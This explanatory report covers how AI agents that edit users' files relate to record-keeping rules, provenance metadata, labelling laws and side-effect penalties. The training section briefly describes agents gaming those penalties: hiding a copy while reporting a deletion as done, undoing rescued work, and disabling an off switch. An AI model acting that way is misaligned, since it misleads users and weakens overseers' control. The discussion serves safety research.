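Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used to require broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, to keep any electronic records only on storage that nobody could rewrite or erase, usually called WORM ("write once, read many"). In 2022 the SEC changed the rule to let firms choose between WORM and an audit trail that allows them to re-create an original record after someone has modified or deleted it.

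The second option, an audit trail, must make it possible to re-create the original record. Dechert's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Rule 17a-4 Electronic Recordkeeping Requirement* (2022) quotes the terms, which require the trail to show every change to or deletion of a record or any part of it, when it happened, and who did it. If a clerk changes the price on a trade from $41.20 to $42.10, an entry such as "price edited, 2:02 pm, J. Smith" isn't enough, because the system must also store the $41.20.

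When an agent regenerates a whole document, the simplest way to meet that standard is to save a copy first. Asking the agent to reconstruct the original from the new text would not be reliable enough, because models made errors when they had to reverse edits in Microsoft's test. Another problem is that when an agent works under its user's account, the log may attribute the agent's changes to the user.

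Brokers had wanted the change for years. According to the law firm Davis Polk, a record that can't be altered is of little use in a business whose data change constantly, so firms kept one set of records for daily work and a second set only for the regulator. They typically answered the regulator's requests from the first set. Another law firm, Goodwin (2022), expected firms to keep doing this after they had to comply with the new rule in May 2023, and to re-create an original only when SEC staff believed they needed one. Most saved copies of users' files would probably also go unopened until something went wrong.

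### National archives on AI

National archives have begun to issue guidance on AI, but they have paid more attention to text that AI produces than to files it changes. One of the most detailed examples is *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, which the US National Archives and Records Administration sent to federal agencies on 21 August 2026. The memo doesn't mention AI agents. Of the five common uses it lists, asking an AI platform to review and revise a document is the closest to an agent's edit.

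Under this memo, an agency often doesn't have to keep the original. It may destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, once the later record exists. A draft that an agent has turned into a final report would usually qualify, and a preliminary draft that never circulated may not be a federal record at all. The edit log has no special protection either. If an employee switches on an audit trail for convenience, NARA treats it as a personal file, and it becomes a record only if the agency uses it officially, such as in an investigation.

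Australian guidance is more directly relevant. The State Records Office of Western Australia's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Record Keeping* (2026) applies to records "created or affected by AI", so it covers existing files that an agent has rewritten. In *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies*, the National Archives of Australia asks agencies to preserve the four ISO qualities in AI-generated records, and to decide according to risk which outputs, prompts, inputs and sources to keep. It also warns that AI systems generally lack the functions of a proper record-keeping system.

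The New Zealand Government says that AI doesn't change what counts as a public record, so the existing duties apply whatever the technology. On that view, a department whose AI agent overwrites a public record is in the same position as if a clerk had done it by hand.

### Destruction on a schedule

Archivists also decide what to destroy through appraisal, which means judging which records have lasting value and how long to keep the others. Queen Mary University of London's *ISO 15489* quotes the standard's definition of records management, which covers records from their creation to their "use and disposition". Disposition usually means destruction, or transfer to an archive for the few records with lasting value. BSI's *BS ISO 15489-1:2016* (2016), the British edition, states that people should have access to a record "for as long as it is required".

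NARA's *AC 03.2026* (2026), a memo to US federal agencies, says that they must have an approved retention schedule for every record they create or maintain, and must hand over permanent records on the scheduled date. Only about 1–3% of federal records end up in the National Archives permanently. Agencies destroy the rest because old records cost money, clutter searches and can leak. Privacy law in many countries also forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary.

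Records management doesn't support a rule that agents must keep every original forever. Suppose a clinic destroys its letters after eight years, and in the second year an agent reformats them all and saves the originals in a hidden folder. Unless those originals are also scheduled for deletion, they will still exist after the clinic believes it has destroyed the letters. A records manager would want each saved copy to have a retention period that ends no later than the date the record itself must be destroyed.

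Part 11, by contrast, requires the audit trail to last at least as long as the record. That makes sense for a drug trial, where an inspector may ask questions years later. For most files on a home computer, a saved copy needs to last only until someone has had a fair chance to notice the damage, which can take months if the error is silent.

### Whose interests the rules protect

Archival and record-keeping rules mostly protect people other than the record keeper. Patients depend on the drug company's batch tests, and investors depend on their broker's trade records. NARA expects agencies' policies to protect the rights of the government and "of persons affected by it". In all these cases, the record keeper may have a motive to alter the record, and the rule is meant to prevent that.

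Private owners are in a different position. NARA excludes personal files from the definition of a federal record. The ISO definition that Queen Mary quotes covers records kept by a "person", but only those tied to law or business, which leaves out holiday photographs. People may burn their own letters, so it is hard to see why their software should have to preserve them.

That is a good argument against putting a duty on the owner, but a weaker one against putting it on the agent, because a person who asks for a tidier folder hasn't decided to destroy anything. Before digital cameras, a customer was free to cut up her own negatives, but the photo lab wasn't free to make that choice for her. Her right to destroy them was a reason for the lab to be careful, because she couldn't choose to keep negatives the lab had already destroyed.

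If the agent owes the duty to the owner, the owner can waive it, and several of the professional requirements no longer apply. Write-once (WORM) storage would be wrong for a home user because the owner couldn't delete anything from it either. The log only has to help the owner find a file, not satisfy an inspector. The owner is also free to prefer a flattering picture to an accurate one.

Some private files affect other people. A tax authority may ask for receipts, a landlord and a tenant may both rely on an inventory, and siblings may all want the only picture of their grandmother. But the agent usually can't tell which files these are, and the owner may not know yet.

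### How people look after their own files

Whether owners need this protection depends partly on how well they protect themselves. *Highlighting the archives perspective in the personal digital archiving discussion* (Cushing, 2010) points out that both archivists and researchers of how individuals manage their own information have studied this question. Catherine Marshall of Microsoft Research was in the second group. Her *Rethinking Personal Digital Archiving, Part 1* (2008), which drew on five earlier studies and some informal observation, found that people mostly neglected their digital files.

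Paper survives neglect fairly well, and photographs left in a shoebox are usually still there thirty years later. Marshall argues that neglecting digital files is dangerous, because storage media decay, computers get replaced, and people forget what they have and where they put it. The people she studied had lost baby pictures, documents and unfinished novels. Many had made backups but never tried to restore one. Some had accidentally overwritten newer files by restoring old ones, and even sophisticated users couldn't always produce the backups they said they had.

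Marshall's findings weaken two of the usual proposals for protecting files from agents' edits. Telling users to keep their own backups, as Anthropic does, will fail for many of them. Asking users to mark important files in advance won't work well either, because people, she writes, lack the "prescience to know which things they will eventually care about".

Marshall also describes a music lover who copied ageing vinyl records on to expensive reel-to-reel tape. Twenty years later, the tape may be more fragile and harder to play than the vinyl. She suggests that neglect can be safer than "naïve archiving" of this kind. If the owner kept the records, they lost only time and money. An agent that converts a folder of old documents to a newer format takes the same risk, and if it deletes the originals, the user can't go back to them.

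The evidence is 18 years old and comes largely from interviews, so it doesn't show the current rate of loss. Since then, phones have begun to copy photographs to the cloud automatically, which must have saved many when hard drives failed or people lost their phones. Automatic copying protects much less against a bad edit, because the edit syncs too. Marshall didn't favour keeping everything. In the sequel, *Rethinking Personal Digital Archiving Part 2* (2008), she planned to warn readers against taking the gloomier predictions too seriously, and to consider what place loss and forgetting should have.

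### Edited photographs and false memories

When an edited photograph replaces the original, the owner may also lose an accurate memory of what the original showed. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI edits change what people remember having seen. Elizabeth Loftus, the psychologist best known for research on false memories, co-wrote the paper, which was published in April 2025 at CHI, the main conference on how people use computers.

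Two hundred participants in the United States spent two minutes looking through 24 photographs, which included everyday scenes, news pictures and documentary images, then played Pac-Man for two minutes. Four groups of 50 then each saw a different second set: the same photographs, AI-edited versions, short AI-generated videos made from the photographs, or videos made from the edited versions. In the edited sets, AI had altered 12 of the 24 pictures, for example by changing a woman's expression or adding a military vehicle. Finally, participants answered a question about each original picture, with wrong answers counted as false memories, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

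| What participants saw the second time | False memories, out of 12 | Confidence in them |
|---|---|---|
| The same photographs | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| AI videos of the same photographs | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| AI-edited photographs | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| AI videos of the edited photographs | 4.6 | 5.4 |

Editing the photographs therefore added about one and a half wrong answers out of 12, and editing them and turning them into videos added more than two. The groups did about equally well on the 12 pictures that nobody had edited, so the edits were very likely the cause. The effect appeared even though the images were labeled as enhanced by AI, which suggests that a label may not make up for losing the original.

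The result applies only loosely to family albums. Participants had no connection to the pictures and saw each for an average of five seconds, so they had little memory to distort. They also answered within minutes, and some may simply have described the version they saw last. Someone who attended a wedding remembers far more than a photograph of it shows. But she may also look at the edited version for thirty years, which the experiment didn't test.

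Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment directly, and findings in the wider field are disputed. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite a famous 1995 study, in which Loftus and a colleague led people to believe they had got lost in a shopping mall as children, and a later replication in which 35% reported such a memory. *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought* (2025) describes a re-analysis of data from a replication of the mall study, and its title states the conclusion. The dispute is about implanting memories of whole events that never happened. The claim that people misremember a detail after seeing an altered picture is smaller and more plausible.

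A newer experiment with text comes closer to testing whether an original helps. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained errors. The errors worsened their memory of the incident. Two safeguards largely prevented this: actively looking for errors in the report, and watching the officer's body-camera footage. In a conference abstract, Spearing and colleagues call the protection "partial". The footage helped because people watched it, so a saved copy that the owner never opens presumably does nothing for the owner's memory.

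The best evidence on people's own photographs is a small set of interviews, *I'm happy even though it's not real* (Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 12 people in Australia to use an AI tool to edit their own pictures from about one, five and ten years earlier. Most cared more whether a picture matched how the moment had felt than whether it was accurate, and they happily extended backgrounds and removed strangers. Altered faces bothered them much more. Applying an archivist's standard of authenticity would have spoiled much of what they enjoyed.

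Even so, eight of the 12 worried that the edits might change their memories. One woman had swapped hats with a friend on a trip, and asked the tool to put her own hat back on her head. She later reflected that she might forget the swap if the new version stayed on her phone. When she had the tool remove a crowd from a picture, it also removed a landmark on the pier, which left her briefly unsure which of two places she was looking at. Seven participants noticed such losses.

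Wu and colleagues recommend a visible edit history that links each edited picture to its original, so that users can easily compare the two and go back. They didn't measure anyone's memory, so their worry about edited versions replacing originals rests on what participants told them and on earlier studies. But one participant's case supports keeping originals even without evidence about memory. She used the tool to extend the background of an old picture of herself with her mother, and her only remaining copy was on her phone. If an agent had saved the extended version over that copy, she would have had no way to check which parts of the scene were in the original.

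## Can provenance metadata replace the original?

Provenance metadata, which is data stored with a file about where the file came from and how it has changed, can't restore the original of any kind of file. It would have helped the woman who extended the old picture of herself and her mother only a little. Anyone who opened the new version could have learned that AI had added to the background, but nobody could have turned it back into the old one. Metadata is still a good edit log, and it reaches people who will never see a copy saved on the owner's computer.

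### The parts of a manifest

*Content Credentials* (2026), from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, is the leading standard for provenance metadata. C2PA (2026) reports that more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of the standard. Version 2.3 came out in January 2026, and imgkey, a reference site on image provenance, lists version 2.4 as current. The basic parts of the standard are much older than either version.

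A manifest is a block of data, normally embedded in the file it describes. It consists mostly of assertions, which are single statements about the file, such as the camera model. C2PA calls these assertions trust signals and lets people decide how much to trust the file.

One assertion lists the actions taken on the file. Under C2PA's guidance, every standard manifest must include this list, and the list must show whether the program created the file or opened an existing one. Other entries record edits such as cropping or colour changes, and the program can mark which region of a picture it edited.

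Ingredients are the files that an edit started from or drew on. If an ingredient had a manifest, the program can copy that manifest into the new file, so a picture may contain the manifests of several earlier versions, though not normally the versions themselves.

A hash is a short value computed from a file, like the checksums that archives use, but designed so that nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same value. The manifest includes a hash of its file, leaving out the bytes that hold the manifest itself. If anyone changes a single bit of the picture, its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest.

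A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. According to imgkey, the program puts the hashes of all the assertions into one "claim" and signs it. If someone later changes an assertion, it will no longer match its hash, and changing the claim to hide this will invalidate the signature.

### A man on a pier

Suppose a father photographs his daughter on a pier under a dull sky, while a man in a red coat walks past behind her. The camera supports the standard. That evening the father asks an agent to remove the man and brighten the sky. The agent's software also supports the standard, and it saves the edited picture, which now contains two manifests, over the camera's file.

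| | Camera's manifest | Agent's manifest |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Created the file by digital capture | Opened the camera's file, filled one area with AI-generated content, adjusted the colour |
| Ingredients | None | The camera's file, with its manifest |
| Hash | Of the camera's file | Of the edited file |
| Signature | From the camera's maker | From the maker of the editing software |

The camera's hash was computed from a file that no longer exists. This matters to no one until a year later, when police looking for a missing man in a red coat ask for pictures taken on the pier that afternoon.

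| What the police want to know | With the manifests alone | With a saved copy as well |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone changed the picture since the agent signed it? | They can tell | They can tell |
| Did it start as a photograph from this camera? | They can tell, if they trust the signers | They can also check the photograph itself |
| What was in the area that the agent filled? | They can't tell | They can see the man |
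| Did the agent change anything that it didn't list? | They can't tell | They can compare the two pictures |
| Can the father have the old picture back? | No | Yes |

If the father has a saved copy, a program can compute its hash and compare it with the hash in the camera's manifest. A match shows that this is the file the camera signed, and that nobody fabricated it after the police called. The edited picture contains the same manifest, which links the copy to the edit. Metadata therefore makes a saved copy more useful, because the owner can prove what it is.

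The list of actions contains only what the editing software reported, so it can omit changes. If an image model regenerated the whole picture, the daughter's face may have changed slightly without the software detecting it, and the signature would still be valid.

### Why a hash can't rebuild a file

More computing power wouldn't help the police. A typical hash is 256 bits long, while a photograph of 4 megabytes is 32 million bits long. There are vastly more possible files than possible hashes, and on average the number of files of that size that share each hash is

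$$\frac{2^{32{,}000{,}000}}{2^{256}} = 2^{31{,}999{,}744}.$$

Most of the files that match the original's hash would look like noise, but a huge number would be plausible photographs of a pier, some with a man in a red coat and some with a dog. The hash doesn't show which of them is the original. It can only confirm the right file once someone produces it.

A hash can help recover the original in one narrow case. Suppose an agent changes a payment in a plain-text ledger, and the owner knows which payment changed but not the old amount. If the amount was under $10,000, there are a million possibilities to the cent, and a laptop can try each one in the file and check the hash within minutes. This works only if every other byte is unchanged and someone already knows where the error is. The damage that Laban and colleagues measured in long documents would rarely meet either condition.

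A program can also put more of the original into the manifest. The specification allows thumbnails, and a thumbnail of the camera's file would show the red coat, though very small. It also allows embedded data, so a program could presumably include the whole file. The manifest would then contain a saved copy of the original, and everyone who received the father's picture would also receive the unedited version with the man in the red coat.

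Many files that people give to agents, such as scans, old photographs and office documents, have no manifest. The agent's manifest may then record little more than the original's title and format, with no hash for checking a copy. An edit log meant to support saved copies should include a hash of each original, which takes almost no computation or storage.

Embedded metadata is no use for deleted files because it disappears with them. Renaming a file leaves its bytes unchanged, so the manifest remains valid, but it doesn't contain the old name unless someone adds it. A manifest stored separately would survive the file's deletion. C2PA has a special time-stamp manifest that provides "proof of existence" at a given time, but this would not recover a deleted photograph.

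### Lost manifests and doubtful signers

Platforms often remove metadata when they compress an uploaded picture, and a screenshot doesn't include it. C2PA acknowledges in its own explainer that people can remove embedded metadata, according to the technology news site TechInformed. C2PA's remedy is a "soft binding", an invisible watermark or a fingerprint computed from the picture's appearance. Software can use it to look up a copy of the manifest stored elsewhere.

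A soft binding tolerates moderate changes to the picture, as imgkey points out, so it can't show that a file is byte-for-byte the original. Adding a watermark also alters the picture slightly. That is fine for the edited version, but an agent that watermarked the only saved copy would no longer have the original.

The agent may remove a manifest before any platform does. Agents often edit pictures by writing short scripts, and Pillow, a popular Python library for images, drops most metadata on saving unless the script passes it on. So an agent can lose the camera's manifest just by resizing a picture, and it may not tell the user because it didn't notice.

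Provenance metadata works less well for documents than for photographs. The specification has a method for PDFs and allows a separate manifest for files that can't hold one. But C2PA (2025) explains that it defines how to build and check credentials, not how companies implement this, and few programs for writing letters or keeping accounts seem to build or check them. A plain-text ledger has no header to hold a manifest. If the manifest is in a second file, an agent tidying the folder may well separate the two or delete the one it doesn't recognise.

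Even an intact manifest is only as reliable as its signer. Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains that, under the standard, the signature comes from the vendor whose software or hardware made the claim. For the picture on the pier, the father hasn't signed anything, and the software company has vouched for a list it can't have checked by hand. The identity assertion adds a way for a named person to prove who they are and document their part in the file's history. This could help separate what the user did from what the agent did under the user's account.

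C2PA's checks cover whether the assertions belong to the file and whether anyone has tampered with them, but not whether they were true. A model that wrote its own list of actions could therefore get a valid signature on a false list. To prevent this, the list needs to be recorded independently of the editor, as in the FDA's audit trails.

### Two older formats

The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, published a general model of provenance called PROV in 2013. It describes provenance using entities, activities and agents, much as the archivists' PREMIS does. In PROV, the edited picture is an entity derived from the camera's file through an activity, and the agents responsible are the father and the AI model. PROV can describe a spreadsheet or a database row as easily as a photograph, so it suits an agent that handles many kinds of files. But it's a vocabulary with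 no built-in hash or signature, and anyone who can edit the description can change the recorded history.

XMP, a metadata format that Adobe created, is already in many photographs and PDFs. Its edit history can list each action with the time, the software and the parts that changed, but the history is unsigned. Adobe's photo editor Lightroom also uses XMP to store the user's adjustments as instructions. The user can undo any adjustment years later, but only because Lightroom leaves the original image data untouched. If the user loses the raw photograph, the XMP file alone cannot recreate it.

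### What metadata does for other people

Requiring only metadata is still defensible. A manifest is usually much smaller than a photograph, although C2PA offers compression for cases where the manifest is large and the file is small. The manifest also travels with the file, which matters to people who have no access to the owner's computer.

Suppose a landlord asks an agent to brighten the photographs for a flat's inventory, and the agent also smooths away a crack in the wall. A year later, trusting his own pictures, he charges the tenant for the crack. A saved copy of the original on his laptop would show that the crack was already there, but the tenant doesn't know the copy exists. If the inventory picture has a provenance manifest, she can at least find out that AI altered it and ask to see the original.

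A manifest is more useful to the tenant than a saved copy that nobody tells her about, which is a good reason to attach manifests to most AI-edited pictures. The argument is much weaker for the owner, who usually knows that an agent edited the file and wants the missing content. Even the tenant eventually needs the original, because the manifest gives her a reason to doubt the picture but doesn't show her what the wall looks like.

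### Labelling laws

Lawmakers have mainly considered people in the tenant's position. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems for generating audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect it as AI-generated or manipulated, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to those already on the market since 2 December, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Reed Smith adds that pictures and texts made before 2 August need no marking.

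The article exempts systems that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user put in. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret these exceptions, and its press release (European Commission, 2026) gives spelling and grammar correction as an example of standard editing. Brightening the sky is probably exempt, but removing the man probably isn't. An agent that regenerates a whole report to correct its spelling is a harder case, because the user asked for standard editing and received a newly written document.

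The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary way to comply, calls for both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, with fingerprinting or logging as an option. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, says C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's description of signed metadata. The optional logging uses a registry to recognise AI output later, so it wouldn't give the user a copy of the file as it was before the agent changed it.

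California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026, and the state rewrote it on 30 September through SB 1000. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the new version took effect immediately and covers providers of any size, while the old one covered only those with more than a million monthly users. Providers no longer have to offer users a visible label, but they must still embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that their systems create or alter, if technically feasible.

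SB 1000, as published by CalMatters (2026), requires the disclosure to convey the provider, the system and its version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. That is much less than a full C2PA manifest. The father's picture would need the disclosure, but it wouldn't have to identify the camera's file or indicate that anything was missing. The bill doesn't require disclosures for text documents.

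From 1 January 2027, a companion law, AB 2713, bars large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data about the device or system that made a file, as far as this is technically feasible. The law (text from CalMatters, 2026) covers only data in a widely adopted standard format. It does not protect data that could reasonably identify a particular user, so a platform could still remove an entry that names the father.

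These laws are meant to stop deception, and none of them requires anyone to keep the original. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an official analysis of SB 1000, begins with false content that appears genuine. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) presents the new rules under the heading "Know what’s real. Know what’s AI." A provider that omits the disclosure faces a penalty of $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately, but the law sets no penalty for overwriting the user's only copy. Liability law determines whether the user could sue for that loss.

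The difference in purpose is clearest in California's list of "minor modifications", which need no disclosure. The list includes brightness changes, cropping and format conversion. The exemption makes sense in a law about deception, because a crop seldom deceives a viewer. But an agent that crops a cousin out of the only copy of a family photograph permanently destroys part of it, and the law doesn't require the agent's provider to leave a mark in the file.

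## Can agents be trained to avoid changes that cannot be undone?

Training has made AI agents less likely to destroy users' work, but it can't guarantee that they won't. In the late 2010s, researchers looked for a general penalty that would steer a program away from irreversible changes without anyone listing those changes. AI companies now also train for narrower habits, such as leaving a user's own edits alone. The general penalty gives a precise reason to copy a file before editing it, but helps much less in deciding when to delete one.

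### A penalty for lost options

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and learns to act in ways that earn more of it. If the reward covers only the task, the program has no reason to care about anything else. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent that has to remove a computer virus and should not delete files unnecessarily along the way. Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward at every step:

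$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $a_t$ is the agent's action, and $r$ is the reward for the task. The action leads to the state $s_{t+1}$, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state to compare it with. The term $d$ measures how far the two states differ, and $\beta$ sets how much the difference counts.

A simple choice for $d$ is whether the agent can still return to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues reject this because every irreversible action then gets the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. An agent that had already lost one file would have no reason to spare the rest.

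Their alternative, relative reachability, measures how many states the agent has put out of reach:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;\, s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

$S$ is the set of all possible states, and $|S|$ is the number of states. $R(x; y)$ is the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. In the simplest version, called undiscounted, it is the agent's best chance of getting from $x$ to $y$, however long that takes. The "max" means that only losses of reachability count.

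### Three states of one file

Suppose an agent has to shorten a report. The folder can hold only the original, both the original and the edit, or only the edit. From either of the first two states, the agent can reach the other two by saving the edit under a new name, overwriting the original, or deleting one of the two files. Once only the edit is left, the agent can't return to either of the other states unless there is a backup.

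If the agent did nothing, the folder would still hold the original only, so that is the baseline.

| State to reach | From the baseline (original only) | From edit plus original | From edit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Edit plus original | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Edit only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Penalty** | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

Overwriting the original loses two of the three states:

$$d_{RR} = \frac{(1-0) + (1-0) + (1-1)}{3} = \frac{2}{3}$$

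Saving the edit alongside the original loses nothing, so the penalty is zero. This gives the agent a reason to keep the original, even without instructions about copies.

A discounted version also counts the steps needed to get back. It defines reachability as $\gamma_r^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps on the shortest route and $\gamma_r$ is a number below 1. With $\gamma_r = 0.9$, the penalty is 0.63 for overwriting and 0.03 for keeping both files, because returning to having only the original now takes one step.

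The formula works less well for a whole folder. If each file has its own three states, overwriting one original puts 2/3 of the folder's possible states out of reach, overwriting two rules out 8/9 of them, and overwriting three rules out 26/27. The penalty for overwriting $k$ originals is $1 - 3^{-k}$. The first lost file adds about 0.67, and all later ones combined add at most about 0.33. The penalty is therefore almost the same for three lost files as for three thousand, although it is meant to reflect the amount of damage. Calculating a separate penalty for each file and adding them up would avoid this.

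### Choosing the baseline

The choice of baseline matters a lot when other people and programs also change the folder, but little when the agent is the only one changing it.

The first option for the baseline is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent learned to take the dish off the belt. In a shared folder, an agent trained this way might stop a colleague from deleting an old draft.

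The second option is inaction, the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. This removes the motive to interfere, but some versions of the penalty give the agent a motive to undo its own work. In another test, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the penalty counted an intact vase as a deviation. After collecting its reward, the agent put the vase back on the belt. An agent that rescued a file from the trash might throw it away again for the same reason.

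The third option, stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalized once for each change, at the time of the change, and gains nothing by reversing it later. To catch delayed effects, the method also predicts what would happen later in both cases. Otherwise, an agent could avoid the penalty by moving a file into a temporary folder that a clean-up program empties at midnight, because the file would still exist when the step ended.

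Even this baseline relies on inaction being harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, an agent rescuing files from a failing disk would not be penalized for carelessly losing some of them, since they would have disappeared anyway.

Relative reachability with the stepwise baseline produced the desired behaviour in all three main tests, which used gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares. For each penalty and each world, the researchers tried eight values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a measure of what the designers really wanted. A company could not choose $\beta$ this way for an agent that edits users' files, because nobody has such a measure for the contents of a user's computer.

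### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Relative reachability treats every state as equally worth preserving. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, proposed measuring what the agent could still achieve instead. They give the agent a set of extra goals, called auxiliary reward functions, and penalise actions that change how well it could pursue them:

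$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{|\mathcal{R}|} \big|\, Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \,\big|$$

$$\text{reward after penalty} = R(s,a) - \lambda \cdot \text{PENALTY}(s,a) \,/\, \text{SCALE}(s)$$

In these formulas, $s$ is the current state, $a$ is an action, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing for one step. The set $\mathcal{R}$ contains $|\mathcal{R}|$ auxiliary goals, and $R_i$ is one of them. $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent could collect for that goal if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued the goal as well as possible, with each later step counting for a little less. $\text{SCALE}(s)$ is the sum of these totals over all the auxiliary goals when $a$ is $\varnothing$. $R$ is the reward for the real task, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty.

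Suppose there are two auxiliary goals for the report. One gives a point for every step at which the original exists, and the other gives a point for every step at which the edited version exists. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the totals are as follows.

| Action | Original exists | Edit exists | Penalty | Penalty divided by scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
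| Save the edit beside the original | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Overwrite the original | 0 | 10 | 11 | 0.58 |

With $\lambda$ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, an agent that completes a task worth one point receives 0.96 if it keeps the original file and 0.61 if it overwrites it. Keeping both files still incurs a small penalty because the formula penalises gains as well as losses in what the agent can achieve. Turner and colleagues penalised gains to discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, disabling the switch is a gain, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it.

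In a large folder, this formula has the opposite problem and penalizes the loss of an original too little. If every file has its own pair of goals, the penalty for losing ten originals is ten times the penalty for losing one, which seems right. But the formula divides the penalty by a scale that grows with the number of files, so in a folder of 3,000 photographs, the penalty for losing a single original is about 0.0002. Turner and colleagues also allow designers to base the scale on the penalty for some mild action, which would avoid this problem.

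Surprisingly, the auxiliary goals don't have to be sensible. Turner and his colleagues generated them at random, and in their gridworlds as few as five were enough to prevent side effects such as pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it. Breaking something tends to interfere with many goals at once, including ones nobody has thought of. Turner restates the work in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), where he stresses that the agents avoided side effects "without specification of what counts as a side effect".

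The results also show that too much caution can stop an agent from finishing its task. When $\lambda$ was above 1, the agent never finished, because ending the episode would also have ended its ability to pursue any auxiliary goal.

### A deletion the user wants

Suppose the user reads the shortened report, approves it, and asks the agent to delete the original because it contains a client's bank details. The folder held both versions and now holds only the edit. Two of three states are lost, so the penalty is 2/3, the same as for careless overwriting, because the formula doesn't take into account what the user asked for.

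Krakovna and colleagues anticipated this objection with the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. They reply that when an irreversible step is necessary, the reward for the task should outweigh the penalty. If the deletion is worth one point, the agent will carry it out when $\beta$ is below 1.5. If the effort of saving a copy takes 0.05 points off the agent's reward, it will save one when $\beta$ is above 0.075. With $\beta$ between these two values, the agent keeps originals by default and deletes them on request.

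That is a good answer for an agent that understands the request. But an agent that misreads "clean up my desktop" as a request for permanent deletion expects the same reward as if the user had asked for that. The penalty is also the same, so any $\beta$ that allows a deletion the user wants also allows the mistaken one.

Other proposals rely on human input. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more heavily than others and learning the weights from human feedback. They also discuss a 2018 method by Zhang and others, in which the agent may change certain features of the world freely and asks a supervisor about the rest. This is close to an approval prompt. Turner and colleagues describe training as a repeated exchange in which designers correct a faulty reward after seeing its effects. They admit that correction is futile if the agent has already destroyed what the correct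 reward would have protected.

The penalty also gives an agent a reason to hide a copy of the original somewhere else and report the deletion as done. The agent would avoid the penalty because every state would still be reachable. This is roughly what the trash does, and most users would be glad of it for an old draft, but the client with the bank details would not.

### From gridworlds to language models

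There is little evidence that any company has trained a file-editing agent with either penalty. Krakovna and colleagues concede that the exact version of their penalty isn't practical beyond gridworlds, because it requires calculating the reachability of every state from every other. A folder of only 100 files, each either present or deleted, has $2^{100}$ possible states, or about $10^{30}$. Their experiments also used a perfect simulator to work out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

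Researchers haven't abandoned the idea. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation, which it describes as encouraging "conservative, reversible behavior".

Most of these methods may be unnecessary for files, though, because a program can check whether the original is recoverable by looking for a copy and comparing checksums. Much of the difficulty in the theory comes from objects such as vases and sushi, which nobody can copy before the agent starts work.

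### Written instructions to the model

Companies that train language models can explain in words what they want, which makes requested deletions easier to handle. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives advice on side effects and backups, along with the example of archiving email instead of deleting it. A deletion the user clearly asked for isn't a side effect, so the document doesn't discourage it the way a penalty would.

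OpenAI also distinguishes two ways an agent can do harm by accident. It may pursue the wrong goal, as with the cleared desktop, or it may understand the task but make a mistake carrying it out. For the first, OpenAI recommends that the agent consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask when appropriate. For the second, its suggestions include controlling side effects and expressing uncertainty.

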